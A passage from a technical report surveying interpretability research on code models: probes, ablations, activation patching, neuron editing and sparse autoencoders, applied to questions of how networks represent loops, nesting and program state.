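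As a first test, the group trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 cells on an artificial language of parentheses and digits. Parentheses can nest up to four deep, and each digit gives the current depth, as in `0(1(22)1)0`. The cells changed mostly at parentheses. When the group selected the start of a level-four stretch, several cells were on, and the matches were other level-four stretches.

The same cells were also on at an empty pair of parentheses at level four, which contains no digit. This makes it more likely that they reflect depth than that they respond to the digit 4, which would produce many of the same matches. But with a limit of four levels, the network has to distinguish only five situations and could have a separate set of cells for each, so the result doesn't show that it had a counter that would work at level five.

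The test also found several cells for level four, whereas a search for a single depth cell might have stopped at the first. If each of these cells is enough to identify the level, removing one may change little.

On real data, Strobelt and colleagues found that single interpretable cells were rare. In English text and DNA sequences, the main exceptions were cells for quotes, brackets and commas. Groups of cells were more informative. In a network trained on newspaper text, selecting a noun phrase retrieved almost entirely other noun phrases, and the pattern of which cells were on separated noun phrases from verb phrases. Single cells were much more meaningful in a network trained on the chords of pop songs, where one cell could stay on from the start of a standard progression until it resolved. They attribute this to the chords' regular long-term structure. Code is also full of brackets and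 regular blocks, which may be why Karpathy and colleagues found readable cells in it. Strobelt and colleagues did not report a test on code, and they caution that the tool can suggest a hypothesis but not confirm it.

### The dimensions of code2vec

The evidence for distributed encoding comes from code2vec, which, unlike the later code2seq, has no recurrent part. Both models represent a program by paths between the leaves of its syntax tree. Code2vec takes a weighted average of the path vectors to get one vector of 384 numbers for a whole method, and predicts the method's name from that vector.

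Rabin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Demystifying Dimensions of Source Code Embeddings*, studied how information about a method's name is distributed across code2vec's 384 dimensions. They took the ten most common method names in a large collection of Java code, such as `equals`, `main` and `setUp`. For each name, they trained a support vector machine classifier to separate 1,000 methods with that name from 1,000 with one of the other nine names. They compared code2vec's dimensions with 33 features that two of them had chosen by hand, such as whether the method prints a line.

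They ranked the features by information gain, which measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$IG = H(\text{label}) - H(\text{label} \mid \text{feature})$$

With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the label has an uncertainty of 1 bit, so a feature that determined the label by itself would have a gain of 1. For `equals`, a few handcrafted features had most of the gain, whereas the gains of code2vec's dimensions were higher on average and more evenly distributed. Rabin and colleagues then retrained two of the classifiers on only the top quarter of the features. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

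| Features | `main`, all | `main`, top quarter | `setUp`, all | `setUp`, top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 98.62 | 98.62 | 96.61 | 96.28 |
| Handcrafted | 95.72 | 93.50 | 86.89 | 80.11 |

Code2vec lost almost nothing, while the handcrafted features lost 2.2 and 6.8 points. The comparison is less fair than it looks, because a quarter of code2vec's vector is 96 dimensions and a quarter of the handcrafted list is about 8 features. The list was also bound to be uneven, since it combined separate clues for ten names. Only two of the 33 features were chosen for `main` and four for `equals`.

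The test also kept the best dimensions and removed the weakest, so it shows that 96 dimensions are sufficient for these two names and that the other 288 are not necessary. Rabin and colleagues did not test whether the best 96 are necessary, which would require removing them and training on the rest. They suggest that much of the vector may be superfluous and could be cut. The even spread may also depend on the choice of axes, as in the earlier example of a rotated hidden state.

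Above all, the property being predicted was the method's name, not its loops. Loops came in only indirectly, in a separate comparison where the group added 14 complexity measures, including the number of loops and decisions, to the handcrafted features. The average F1 score rose from 88.6 to 90.2, so some of those measures help to predict names. But the result doesn't separate the effect of loops from that of the other thirteen measures, or show where code2vec would represent loops.

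An earlier system, *NeuroVectorizer* (2019), did apply code2vec to loops. It passes each loop's vector to a learning agent, which chooses how the compiler should vectorise the loop, that is, process several iterations at once. The idea is that similar loops get similar vectors and need similar settings. The system uses the whole vector but doesn't identify which dimensions matter, and because every input is a loop, it can't show what distinguishes loops from other code.

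### Small models trained on trees and graphs

*DeepCodeProbe* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) returned to small networks with a method adapted from AST-Probe, the transformer study that recovered whole syntax trees. It probed four models, three of which process syntax trees with recurrent networks. The fourth, FuncGNN, is a graph network that takes control-flow graphs as input and estimates how many edits would turn one into the other, in order to find duplicated code. For each program, the probe had to predict every node's position, label and connections (children in a tree, edges in a graph). The table gives accuracy in percent.

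| Model | Input | Positions | Connections | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST-NN, C | syntax tree in pieces | 8.65 | 8.63 | 8.65 |
| AST-NN, Java | syntax tree in pieces | 8.33 | 8.09 | 8.65 |
| SummarizationTF | syntax tree | 13.83 | 14.79 | 14.79 |
| CodeSumDRL | syntax tree and text | 41.60 | 33.92 | 28.08 |
| FuncGNN | control-flow graph | 43.36 | 98.51 | 39.26 |

The probe's 98.51 percent, which looks like the strongest result on control flow in any small model, shows that FuncGNN preserves the edges it receives as input. It doesn't show that FuncGNN can derive them from code. Majdinasab and colleagues describe a comparison with untrained networks as a safeguard but report no probe scores for those networks. An untrained FuncGNN might score nearly as well.

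The group also removed the edges' direction by adding a reversed copy of every edge when preparing the graphs for the probe. In `sum_even`, the edge from line 5 back to the loop header in line 3 would look the same as a jump forward from line 3 to line 5, and the edge from line 4 back to line 3 would merge with the edge from line 3 to line 4. A probe could recover all these connections without any information about which statements repeat.

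Two of the three recurrent models did much better on an easier question, whether each node has any children. AST-NN reached 99.17 percent on C and 97.50 on Java, and SummarizationTF reached 73.64. CodeSumDRL reached only 43.21, not far above its 33.92 for connections. Majdinasab and colleagues conclude that small models learn an abstraction of the syntax that is sufficient for their task. Making the networks bigger changed little. CodeSumDRL's score on positions rose from 41.60 to 50.41 with twice as many units, but fell back to 43.67 at eight times the original size. All these probes read whole vectors, as did the one that Srikant and colleagues applied to a GRU-based seq2seq model in 2022, so they provide no evidence about single cells.

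### Code2seq itself

No published study appears to probe code2seq for loops or recursion. *A Survey on Machine Learning Techniques for Source Code Analysis* (2021) mentions work by Pour and colleagues that tests the robustness of code2vec, code2seq and CodeBERT on programs altered to mislead them, but such tests examine a model's output, not its internal vectors.

A probe on code2seq would need unusually strict baselines. Loops are already nodes in the input, so a probe could probably detect them even in an untrained network. Nesting is nearly as easy to detect. If a loop contains a branch, paths down to the innermost statement pass through `For` and then `If`, and if the branch contains the loop, the order is reversed. The paths alone would therefore be enough to distinguish the matched pairs that defeat a bag-of-words probe. The useful measure is how much better the probe does on a trained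 code2seq than on an untrained one.

Recursion raises a different problem because a recursive method calls itself by the name that code2seq has to predict, so that name must be masked in the training data. If a placeholder replaces the name everywhere, a placeholder in the body marks the method as recursive, and a probe could simply detect the placeholder.

### Why both findings can be true

Karpathy saw no conflict between interpretable cells and a distributed representation. In a single blog post, he estimated that 5 percent of cells were interpretable and called the hidden state as a whole "largely distributed".

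One would expect this from how the properties differ. The current depth helps a network predict the next character of C code at every step, and it is a single number that goes up and down by one. An LSTM's gates act on each cell separately, so a single cell is a convenient place to store that number. A method's name depends on many weak clues, and the Java collection that Rabin and colleagues used contains about 3.5 million different names. code2vec's vectors have 384 dimensions, too few for each name to have its own.

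Whether one cell can have a longer memory than its neighbours depends on the architecture. An LSTM cell can, but a coordinate in CodeSSM, the state space model that Wu and colleagues compared with a transformer, can't, because all the coordinates in a layer share one filter in each direction. Searching CodeSSM for one long-memory cell would therefore make little sense. The model still retained information over long distances. It was pretrained on sequences of 256 tokens, but its hidden states captured data flow in programs of up to 8,000 tokens.

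The criteria also differ, and one network could satisfy both. Suppose that a property is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the first of 100 cells matches it exactly. The other 99 each contain a tenth of the signal plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Colouring the text by the first cell would show a perfect detector, but a probe on the other 99 would still be right 84 percent of the time. The first cell is sufficient but not strictly necessary, so the encoding is neither localised nor fully distributed by the definitions used here.

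The missing experiment for Karpathy's indentation cell would be to hold the cell's value fixed while the network reads a nested block and measure whether the probability of a closing brace changes.

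## Ablating and editing neurons, layers and attention heads

Researchers test whether a network uses the information a probe can decode by changing part of the network and measuring the effect on its output. In transformer code models, some of these changes impair the model's ability to use one programming language or software library far more than the rest of its coding ability. No published study appears to have shown a similarly selective effect on loops, branches or recursion.

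### Removing a neuron, a weight or a layer

The simplest intervention is zero ablation, which sets the values of selected neurons to 0 while the model runs. To test whether a set of neurons has a role in loops, a researcher ablates them on programs with and without loops, then repeats the test with the same number of randomly chosen neurons. If ablating the selected neurons reduces performance on loops much more than ablating random ones, and barely affects other code, the model depends on the selected neurons for something that loops need. These neurons may store information about loops, or they may supply a signal that other neurons need to read it.

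If ablating these neurons changes nothing, the model doesn't need them for the programs tested. They may still carry the information, because the model could be using a copy of it elsewhere.

Zero can also be an abnormal value for a neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 4 and 6, and slightly higher inside loops. Setting it to 0 gives the later layers an input that never occurred in training, and the output may get worse for reasons unrelated to loops. Mean ablation instead sets the activation to its average over many programs, here about 5, which removes the variation and keeps the usual level. But the average can be abnormal too. If a neuron's activation is 1 inside loop bodies and 0 elsewhere, and a fifth of all tokens are in loop bodies, its mean is 0.2, a value it never has.

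Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero for every input, so it can cut one connection of a neuron and leave the others. Researchers often prune as much as they can while the model still performs a task. The remaining weights are then sufficient for that task, but a different order of pruning might have left a different set. If pruning a weight has no effect, the task doesn't need that connection while the others remain. Retraining after pruning makes the result harder to interpret, because it may move the function to other weights.

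Skipping a layer is much coarser than ablating a single neuron or attention head. A transformer layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so a researcher can skip the layer by passing the hidden state on unchanged. In the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model, this removes 14 attention heads and 4,864 feed-forward neurons. A large effect shows that something in the layer matters, but only a comparison with other tasks can show whether it matters for loops in particular. If there is no effect, either the layer is unnecessary for the task or later layers have compensated.

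### Copying a state from another run

Activation patching replaces an internal state with one that the model computed on a different input. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, lists uses of the method that range from arithmetic to the recall of facts. The `for` loop that adds the numbers from 1 to 3 can serve as an example:

1. Run the model on program A, which contains `range(1, 4)` and leaves 6 in `total`. Save the hidden states.
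2. Run it on program B, which is identical except for `range(1, 3)` and leaves 3.
3. Run it on B again, but at one layer replace the hidden state of the colon after `range(1, 3)` with the saved state of the colon in A.
4. Compare the logits of the two answers. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Let $d$ be the logit of "6" minus the logit of "3". The share of the gap that the patch closes is

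$$s = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_B}{d_A - d_B}$$

Suppose $d$ is 4.0 on A, −2.0 on B and 2.5 after the patch. The share is then (2.5 + 2.0) / (4.0 + 2.0) = 0.75. As a control, the researcher copies in states from the same layer and position in randomly chosen programs, and $d$ averages −0.2.

| State copied into the run on B | Logit difference | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | 0% |
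| Random donors (average) | −0.2 | 30% |
| Program A | 2.5 | 75% |
| Unmodified run on A, for comparison | 4.0 | 100% |

The random donors contain no particular evidence for the answer 6, but they close 30 percent of the gap because they overwrite some of the evidence for 3. A model with no preference between 3 and 6 would have a difference of 0, which would close a third of the gap. Only the other 45 percentage points depend on the state having come from A.

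Those 45 points could arise even if the state contains only the number 4 from the text, and not the number of iterations. A donor with `range(2, 5)` would help distinguish the two, because that loop also runs three times but adds up to 9. An answer of 6 from the patched model would suggest that the state contains the iteration count, and 9 would suggest that it contains the bounds.

If patching a state doesn't change the answer, that state alone was not enough to change it. The information might be elsewhere, or later layers might still read the original 3 from B's text. Patching avoids artificial values such as zero, but it can create combinations of states that never occur in normal use, such as one state from a three-iteration loop among many from a two-iteration loop.

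#### Patching one place at a time

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) examined another limit of patching. A patch measures a head's effect while everything upstream is normal, and that effect may differ once another head has changed.

Their analysis explains why redundancy is so hard to detect. Take the two duplicate neurons from the earlier example. If their values are $a$ and $b$, the later unit's response is

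$$y = 1 - (a-1)(b-1)$$

Inside a loop both values are 1, so the product stays at zero unless both change.

Kadu and colleagues counted how many such terms can go undetected. A cubic formula in two variables has 10 coefficients. If the first component affects the second linearly, patching one component at a time can determine only 7 combinations of these coefficients, which leaves 30 percent of the possibilities untested. With five components, it determines 16 out of 56 and leaves 71.4 percent untested.

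The problem was milder in real models. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, patching one place at a time never missed cubic interactions completely. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction the theory predicted showed up more than ten times as strongly, in mean square, when both places were patched together. In a well-known GPT-2 circuit for completing sentences with the right name, changing an upstream head altered a downstream head's effect by a median of only 2.62 percent. Kadu and colleagues call this result exploratory, and it concerns English sentences rather than code.

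### Editing a feed-forward layer

An edit changes the model's weights. For a feed-forward layer, the usual description is in terms of keys and values:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^{T})V$$

Each neuron has a key, which is a row of $K$, and a value, which is the matching row of $V$. The better the incoming vector $x$ matches the key, the more of the value the layer adds to the hidden state. Setting a key to zero permanently zero-ablates the neuron, because its activation is then zero for every input. Changing the value changes what the neuron adds to the hidden state but not which inputs activate it.

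A successful edit shows that changing the weights can control a behaviour, but the information behind that behaviour may come from elsewhere. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) gives an example, although its "loops" are passages that a model repeats endlessly, not program loops. In one model, ablation gave the strongest signal in layers 13 to 15, but the edit that worked best was in layers 10 and 12. An edit may fail because it was in the wrong place or because the model has another route to the same output.

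### Neurons for numbers, strings and languages

Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Pretrained Source-code Models using Neuron Redundancy Analyses*, used a probe to search for important neurons in CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder and a Python version of CodeGPT. Each model has 9,984 neurons, defined as coordinates of the hidden states, with 768 in the embedding layer and 768 in each of the 12 layers above it. Any result about single neurons therefore depends on the choice of axes.

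The probe had to identify a token's type. The first version, with 44 types, was 99 percent accurate on CodeBERT but also reached 77 percent on a control task with random labels, because symbols such as `=` always have the same type. Sharma and colleagues then kept only names, keywords, strings and numbers, and removed words that occurred in both the training and test data. Accuracy fell to 91 percent and control accuracy to 23 percent.

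Sharma and colleagues ranked the neurons by their probe's weights and listed the words that most activated the top-ranked ones. For a "number" neuron in UniXcoder, these were 200, 201, 100, `print` and 111. A "string" neuron in CodeBERT is in the embedding layer, before any attention, so it can't respond to the surrounding code. The closest match to control flow is a GraphCodeBERT neuron whose top word was `break`, but its other four were short strings such as `'r'`. They suggest that this neuron may be a general "text" neuron, or noise.

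The probe needed only 29 of CodeBERT's 9,984 neurons to reach 94.2 percent accuracy, compared with 91.5 percent when it used all of them. For CodeGPT, 9 neurons were enough. Across token types and two further tasks, defect detection and code search, the smallest sufficient sets ranged from 9 to 499 neurons. Sharma and colleagues call more than 95 percent of the neurons redundant for these tasks, but this applies only to the probe, because they did not remove any neurons from the models. The 29 neurons were enough for the probe but may not be necessary. The neurons were also tied to token types, and the keyword class doesn't distinguish `for` from `import`.

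#### Neurons shared between languages

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, did ablate neurons, in CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first recorded how often each feed-forward neuron was active on text in eleven computer languages and English. After scaling the twelve frequencies so that they add up to 1, they computed the entropy:

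$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_z p_z \log p_z$$

A neuron equally active in all twelve languages scores about 2.48, and a neuron active in only one language scores 0. For each language, Kargaran and colleagues selected low-scoring neurons (about 400 by default), set them to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text in every language.

In Llama 3.1, removing a language's neurons usually hurt the model most on that language. The difference was much less clear for Java and C#, whose programs also have hidden states very similar to those of other languages. In CodeLlama, only English had a clearly separate set of neurons. Removing more than 12,500 neurons sometimes hurt the model more on other languages than on the target language. The group suggests that CodeLlama's heavy training on code led it to use the same neurons for different languages.

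In one of their examples, they applied CodeLlama's output step to its intermediate layers, a method called the logit lens, as the model translated a Java `for` loop into Rust. Where Rust needs the symbol `..` for a range, these layers produced words such as `range`, `until` and `interval`, none of which is a keyword in Java or Rust. The middle layers may represent a range of numbers in a form that isn't specific to either language. However, this is a single example, a range is only one part of a loop, and they did not test whether the translation depended on these intermediate states.

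#### A sharper ranking

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, argued that activity alone is a poor guide. They scored each neuron $n$ for each language $L$ by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the model's loss, which measures how much a small change in the neuron would affect the prediction:

$$\mathrm{PLS}(n,L) = \mathbb{E}_{s \in D_L}\big[\,|a_n(s)| \cdot |\nabla_{a_n(s)}\mathcal{L}(s)|\,\big]$$

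A neuron counted as specific to a language if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its next-highest score. The group set these neurons to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and asked the models to write programs. The table shows the percentage of problems that Llama solved in the target language within three attempts.

| Neurons removed | Number | Before | After | After random removal |
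|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 2,290 | 47.6 | 6.7 | 31.1 |
| Java | 1,008 | 49.4 | 27.4 | 51.2 |
| Python | 4,656 | 46.3 | 7.9 | 37.8 |
| Go | 315 | 34.8 | 4.3 | 32.9 |
| JavaScript | 1,148 | 40.9 | 23.2 | 40.2 |

The Go neurons make up 0.023 percent of the total, and without them the model still solved 44.5 percent of the Python problems. Other sets of neurons were less specific to one language. Removing Llama's Python neurons also cut its JavaScript score from 40.9 to 9.2 percent, although removing Qwen2.5-Coder's Python neurons left its JavaScript score almost unchanged.

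These results show that the model needs these neurons to write working Go, but they don't show what the neurons contribute. A single wrong symbol can make a program fail every test, so damage to the model's handling of one element of Go syntax could cause as many failures as damage to everything it has learned about Go.

The method is also unlikely to find neurons for loops. All five languages have loops, so a general loop neuron would probably fail the 1.5 rule. It might be among the 12,087 neurons that Yin and colleagues classed as language-agnostic. Without those neurons, Llama solved nothing in any language, but removing 12,087 random neurons also cut its scores by 54 to 77 percent. The ablation is too destructive to reveal anything specific about loops.

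### A "loops" key near the output

Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024), in *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models*, came closer to finding a unit for loops. They studied the feed-forward keys of CodeGen-Mono and PolyCoder, which have 2.7 billion weights each. For each of a model's 327,680 keys, they collected the 50 pieces of code that activated it most, then looked for a common theme using text searches and manual inspection.

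Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to particular words, such as `frame` or `assert`, though a key in layer 8 of PolyCoder grouped different ways of reporting errors in Java. Keys in the higher layers responded to topics. For example, one in layer 26 of CodeGen grouped code about images, including code that didn't mention the word. Other keys, which the group calls polysemantic, responded to code with no common theme.

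One PolyCoder key, in layer 31 of 32, has the label "Loops". The three published examples of its triggers are the header of a Java `for` loop over a collection, the end of a counting loop's header (`i++) {`), and `while (mc.find()) {`. The key therefore seems to respond to loop headers regardless of the keyword, which is more than level (a). These examples don't show that the model represents the loop's body or its repetition. Because the layer is so close to the output, the key may mainly help predict the tokens that usually follow a loop header. Three examples are also too few to show how often the key responds to an `if` or misses a loop.

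Haider and colleagues tested edits to keys for software libraries and method names, but not to this key. They set the selected keys to zero and measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly.

| Model and target | Target, before | Target, after | Other code, before | Other code, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, Python `np.` | 61.1 | 41.1 | 61.5 | 58.1 |
| PolyCoder, Go `time.` | 67.2 | 35.4 | 71.5 | 64.6 |
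| PolyCoder, Java `.get(` | 47.7 | 23.5 | 79.8 | 68.9 |

They concluded that the knowledge is localised and that edits can be precise. Accuracy did fall most on the target, but the loss of 10.9 points on other Java code isn't negligible, and the results include no comparison with random keys. The size of the edited sets is also unclear. Haider and colleagues describe them as a small percentage of all keys, but they counted a key as related if the target occurred anywhere among its 50 triggers. A search of this kind for `np.` matched 114,020 keys, more than a third of the model's total.

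#### Concept layers

Yin and colleagues also looked for layers that represent what a program does independently of how it is written. They compared a function's average hidden states before and after replacing its variable names with random strings. They also compared the average hidden states of functions that solve the same problem in different programming languages. Similarity was at or near its highest in layers 8 to 15 of Llama and 31 to 43 of Qwen2.5-Coder. A linear probe for the type of syntax node each token belongs to, such as a function definition or a `for` statement, did worst within these ranges, at layer 9 of Llama and layer 36 of Qwen2.5-Coder. It did best in the earliest layers and recovered towards the output.

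Yin and colleagues call the middle ranges "concept layers". Like the keys in Haider's study, these layers suggest a progression from syntax to more abstract content, with syntax returning when the model has to write code. But the evidence comes from similarity and probes, and the researchers did not skip or ablate the layers. They studied the meaning of whole programs, so the result doesn't indicate where the model represents a loop. A linear probe may also miss syntax that the middle layers encode non-linearly.

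### Heads that attend to control-dependent tokens

Ma and colleagues also counted attention heads that favour tokens related by control dependence, such as those in a loop's header and body. For each span of code, they compared a head's total attention to related tokens with its total attention to all other tokens. They counted the head if the related tokens received significantly more.

| Model or part | Heads, total | Control dependence, Java / C and C++ | Control flow, Java / C and C++ |
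|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 144 | 65 / 93 | 129 / 141 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 144 | 71 / 86 | 136 / 139 |
| UniXcoder | 144 | 50 / 44 | 99 / 82 |
| CodeT5 encoder | 144 | 77 / 91 | 130 / 128 |
| CodeT5+ encoder | 384 | 199 / 252 | 315 / 319 |
| CodeT5+ decoder | 384 | 0 / 0 | 371 / 340 |
| StarCoder | 1,920 | 0 / 0 | 1,372 / 1,844 |

CodeLlama had no control-dependence heads either. Ma and colleagues again point to the decoder's focus on the next token.

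The attention mask probably explains part of the difference. In a left-to-right model, a loop header can't attend to its body, and the body can attend to the header but may be many lines away from it. Control-flow neighbours are usually adjacent lines, so a head that favours recent tokens could count as a control-flow head. This would also explain why nearly all of StarCoder's heads qualified on the C and C++ programs.

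In CodeBERT, 97 percent of the control-dependence heads found with Java also qualified with C and C++. Control dependence covers both loops and branches, and the counts don't separate the two. Ma and colleagues also didn't ablate any heads. StarCoder had no qualifying heads, but it may still have information about control dependence, since a head can pass on something important with a small share of its attention.

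*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) intervenes on heads while a model writes code in several steps. The experiment stops all heads from layer 20 upwards, except a selected set of "goal heads", from attending to the part of the prompt that describes the upcoming task and the progress so far. When the experiment spares the same number of random heads instead, the model repeats the previous step or writes something unrelated. The goal heads were selected for steps in a plan, such as computing a sum, not for control flow.

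### Sparse autoencoders

If single neurons respond to several unrelated things, directions in the hidden state may be better units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to find such directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses autoencoders that expand a hidden state $x$ into a list of features eight times as long:

$$a(x) = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}})$$

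JumpReLU sets every feature below a threshold $\theta$ to zero. A second step rebuilds $x$ from the features that remain, and training favours accurate reconstructions with few active features. Each feature is meant to have one meaning, even if its direction is spread over many neurons. The representation of a loop could then be localised in one feature while being distributed across neurons.

The 2025 paper looked for features that indicate whether code is correct. No published study appears to report a feature for program loops or recursion, or an ablation of features that selectively impairs a model's handling of loops. The closest is the search of Gemma 2 2B described earlier, which found only features for ordinary English words. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) includes a "Recursion" task, but the term refers to a pattern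 in a list of examples, not to functions that call themselves.

A convincing loop feature would be active in the bodies of both `for` and `while` loops and inactive in branches and comments, and removing it would impair the model's handling of loops more than removing comparable features. Those comparison features need to be chosen carefully, because most features are inactive on any given input and removing them does nothing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore draws its random controls from features whose activation differed between the clean and altered versions of at least one training example. In Gemma-2-2B, between about 10,700 and 31,100 features differed on each example, so even one small change to a prompt leaves many candidates.

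### The case for localised encoding

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes the most compact mechanism for a programming task. It trains transformers on Python with most of their weights fixed at zero, then prunes them to isolate the parts needed for a simple choice. One model needs only 12 nodes (rows or columns of weight matrices) and 9 connections to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. This task resembles finding the end of a loop body, since both require the model to keep track of something it opened earlier.

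Training forced this model to be sparse, and an ordinary model may spread the same task over many more units. Quotation marks also don't nest the way loops do.

*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) offers the best patching evidence on code for ordinary models. The researchers wrote 45 sets of short Python functions in which a name or comment could contradict the code, such as "odd" where the code selects even numbers. The versions in each set had the same number of tokens, so the researchers could copy hidden states between matching positions, which they did in CodeLlama-7B-Python and three general models. When the models predicted a function's output, a few states carried most of the signal that patching could recover. These states were at the changed word in the early layers, at a few other tokens in the middle layers, and at the end of the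 prompt in the late layers.

The experiment's design explains two of these three locations. When two prompts differ in one word, the model's internal states can differ only at that word until attention moves the information, and the model has to produce its answer at the last position. The middle stage is the main finding, because the signal could have spread over many tokens but didn't. The signal may still be distributed across the thousands of neurons in each state. The study concerns conflicting cues rather than loops.

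### The case for distributed encoding

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) has the clearest evidence that a capability can involve a large part of a network. It studies induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. They help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. Mean-ablating the five heads that behaved most like induction heads in each of several language models removed between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of the benefit from repetition. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a "community" of 443 of the 1,024 heads removed 97.1 percent of that benefit.

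In the four models where the top five heads mattered on their own, the damage from removing them plus the damage from removing the rest of the community was well over the damage from removing the whole community at once. The two groups must therefore contribute to much of the same benefit. Redundancy alone would not explain this pattern, because if either group could replace the other, removing one would do little damage and removing both would do a lot.

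Supporters of localised encoding can argue that the 443 heads are still a specific set, since removing the same number of other heads destroyed only 2.9 percent. But removing a control set that matched the community layer by layer, and unavoidably shared 222 heads with it, destroyed 90.5 percent, so the community has no small core that accounts for everything. The task used repeated random tokens, and a loop in a program may need fewer heads or more.

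The difficulty of finding separate neurons for each language in CodeLlama also seems to support distributed encoding, but this evidence is weaker, because a failed search may only mean that the neurons were ranked poorly. Kargaran and colleagues could not clearly separate Java's neurons from those of other languages in Llama 3.1 8B, but Yin and colleagues found 1,008 neurons in the same model whose removal cut the Java score by 44 percent and no other language's score by more than 9 percent. A ranking that compared loops with branches, instead of Java with Go, might likewise find units that earlier searches missed.

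## How transformers carry out a loop, layer by layer

Loops make a program's run-time state, level (d), hard for a transformer to represent. In the `for` loop that adds the numbers from 1 to 3, the line `total = total + i` appears once but produces three results, one after another. The model has only one hidden state per layer for each token of that line. It can write the results out as text, compute them in sequence inside its layers, or find a shortcut to the final value.

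In *Code Execution with Pre-trained Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained CodeExecutor, a 12-layer transformer, to write out the number of each line as a program runs it and the values of the variables afterwards. It got this entire trace right for 33.4 percent of the test programs, which came from programming contests. Two members of the group also checked 50 traces by hand. They judged 21 of 25 loops correct, or 84 percent, and the other four had the wrong number of iterations. With so few loops, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 95 percent. These results cover only the output. CodeExecutor can use each step it writes to work out the next, so its layers needn't carry out more than one step at a time.

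### Program states without loops

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, looked for states that a model doesn't write down. They trained a transformer with 350 million weights on 500,000 random programs for Karel, a robot that moves around an 8-by-8 grid. Five pairs of grids before each program showed the robot's world at the start and end, but the training text never showed the states in between. The trained model wrote a correct program for 92.4 percent of new sets of grids. As the model wrote, they used probes to try to read the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle stood in front of it.

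If the hidden states contained only a list of the operations so far, a powerful probe might learn to execute the list itself. Jin and Rinard tested this by keeping the hidden states and changing the rules of the language. In one version, left and right turns swapped meanings. In a more extreme version, every operation changed; "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They retraced the programs under the new rules and trained new probes to predict the resulting program states from the original hidden states. If the hidden states held only a list, probes should have learned the new rules about as easily as the old ones. The table gives the probes' average accuracy for the current state, in percent.

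| Probe | Real rules | Left and right swapped | All operations changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Accuracy fell in every case, which suggests that the hidden states reflect the real rules. The swap has a small effect partly because a mirrored path is easy to work out from the original. But the largest probe still reached 76.1 percent under the harsher rules, so it may be computing some of the answers itself rather than extracting them from the hidden states.

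None of these programs contains a loop, a branch or a function call. Each operation runs once, in order, so it corresponds to a single program state. Jin and Rinard also averaged the hidden states over all layers, so their results can't show which layers hold the information. But their control would suit loops well. One could train a second probe to read the value `total` would have if `+` meant subtraction.

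### One computation in two forms

The most detailed study of loops inside a transformer compares programs that differ in form but compute the same thing. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, a paper also listed as *From Brewing to Resolution*, started from an earlier report about rewriting programs without changing their results. Among the rewrites in that report, unrolling loops lowered models' accuracy the most. This pair is adapted from one of theirs:

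```
# loop
def run(count, first, second):
    u, v = first, second
    for _ in range(count):
        u, v = v, u + 1
    return u

result = run(3, 2, 5)

# unrolled
def run():
    u, v = 2, 5
    u, v = v, u + 1
    u, v = v, u + 1
    u, v = v, u + 1
    return u

result = run()
```

Each update replaces `u` with `v`, and `v` with the old `u` plus 1. The pair (u, v) goes from (2, 5) to (5, 3), (3, 6) and (6, 4), so both programs return 6. A comment after the code prompts the model for the value of `result`, and the model has to supply the next token. All correct answers are single digits, so the researchers can compare layers without accounting for answer length.

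The loops run two, three or four times. Some add to one variable, some count the items that pass a test, and some update two variables together, as above. Chen and colleagues generated 4,050 programs in each form and another 4,050 in each of four other families, which cover copying values, arithmetic, branches and nested function calls. They tested 16 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights and examined the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in most detail.

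The two forms differ in more than the loop. In both the published pair and the adaptation, the loop version has the starting values and the number of iterations in the last line of code, just before the question. The unrolled version has the starting values near the top and doesn't include the number of iterations. A difference in results could therefore come from the position of the starting values or from the explicit count.

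### When the answer becomes available and when it becomes ready

Chen and colleagues applied two tests to each layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt. The first, for "availability", is a linear probe that chooses among the ten digits and an eleventh option, "no single digit". Availability corresponds to what this report calls decodable.

The second test, for "readiness", is a form of activation patching that asks whether the model's own later layers can read the answer:

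1. Run the model on the full prompt and save the last token's hidden state after layer $\ell$.
2. Run it on the question alone, without the code.
3. After layer $\ell$ of this second run, replace the last token's hidden state with the saved one and let the remaining layers finish.
4. Subtract the logits that the question produces without any replacement, and see which digit has the highest score.

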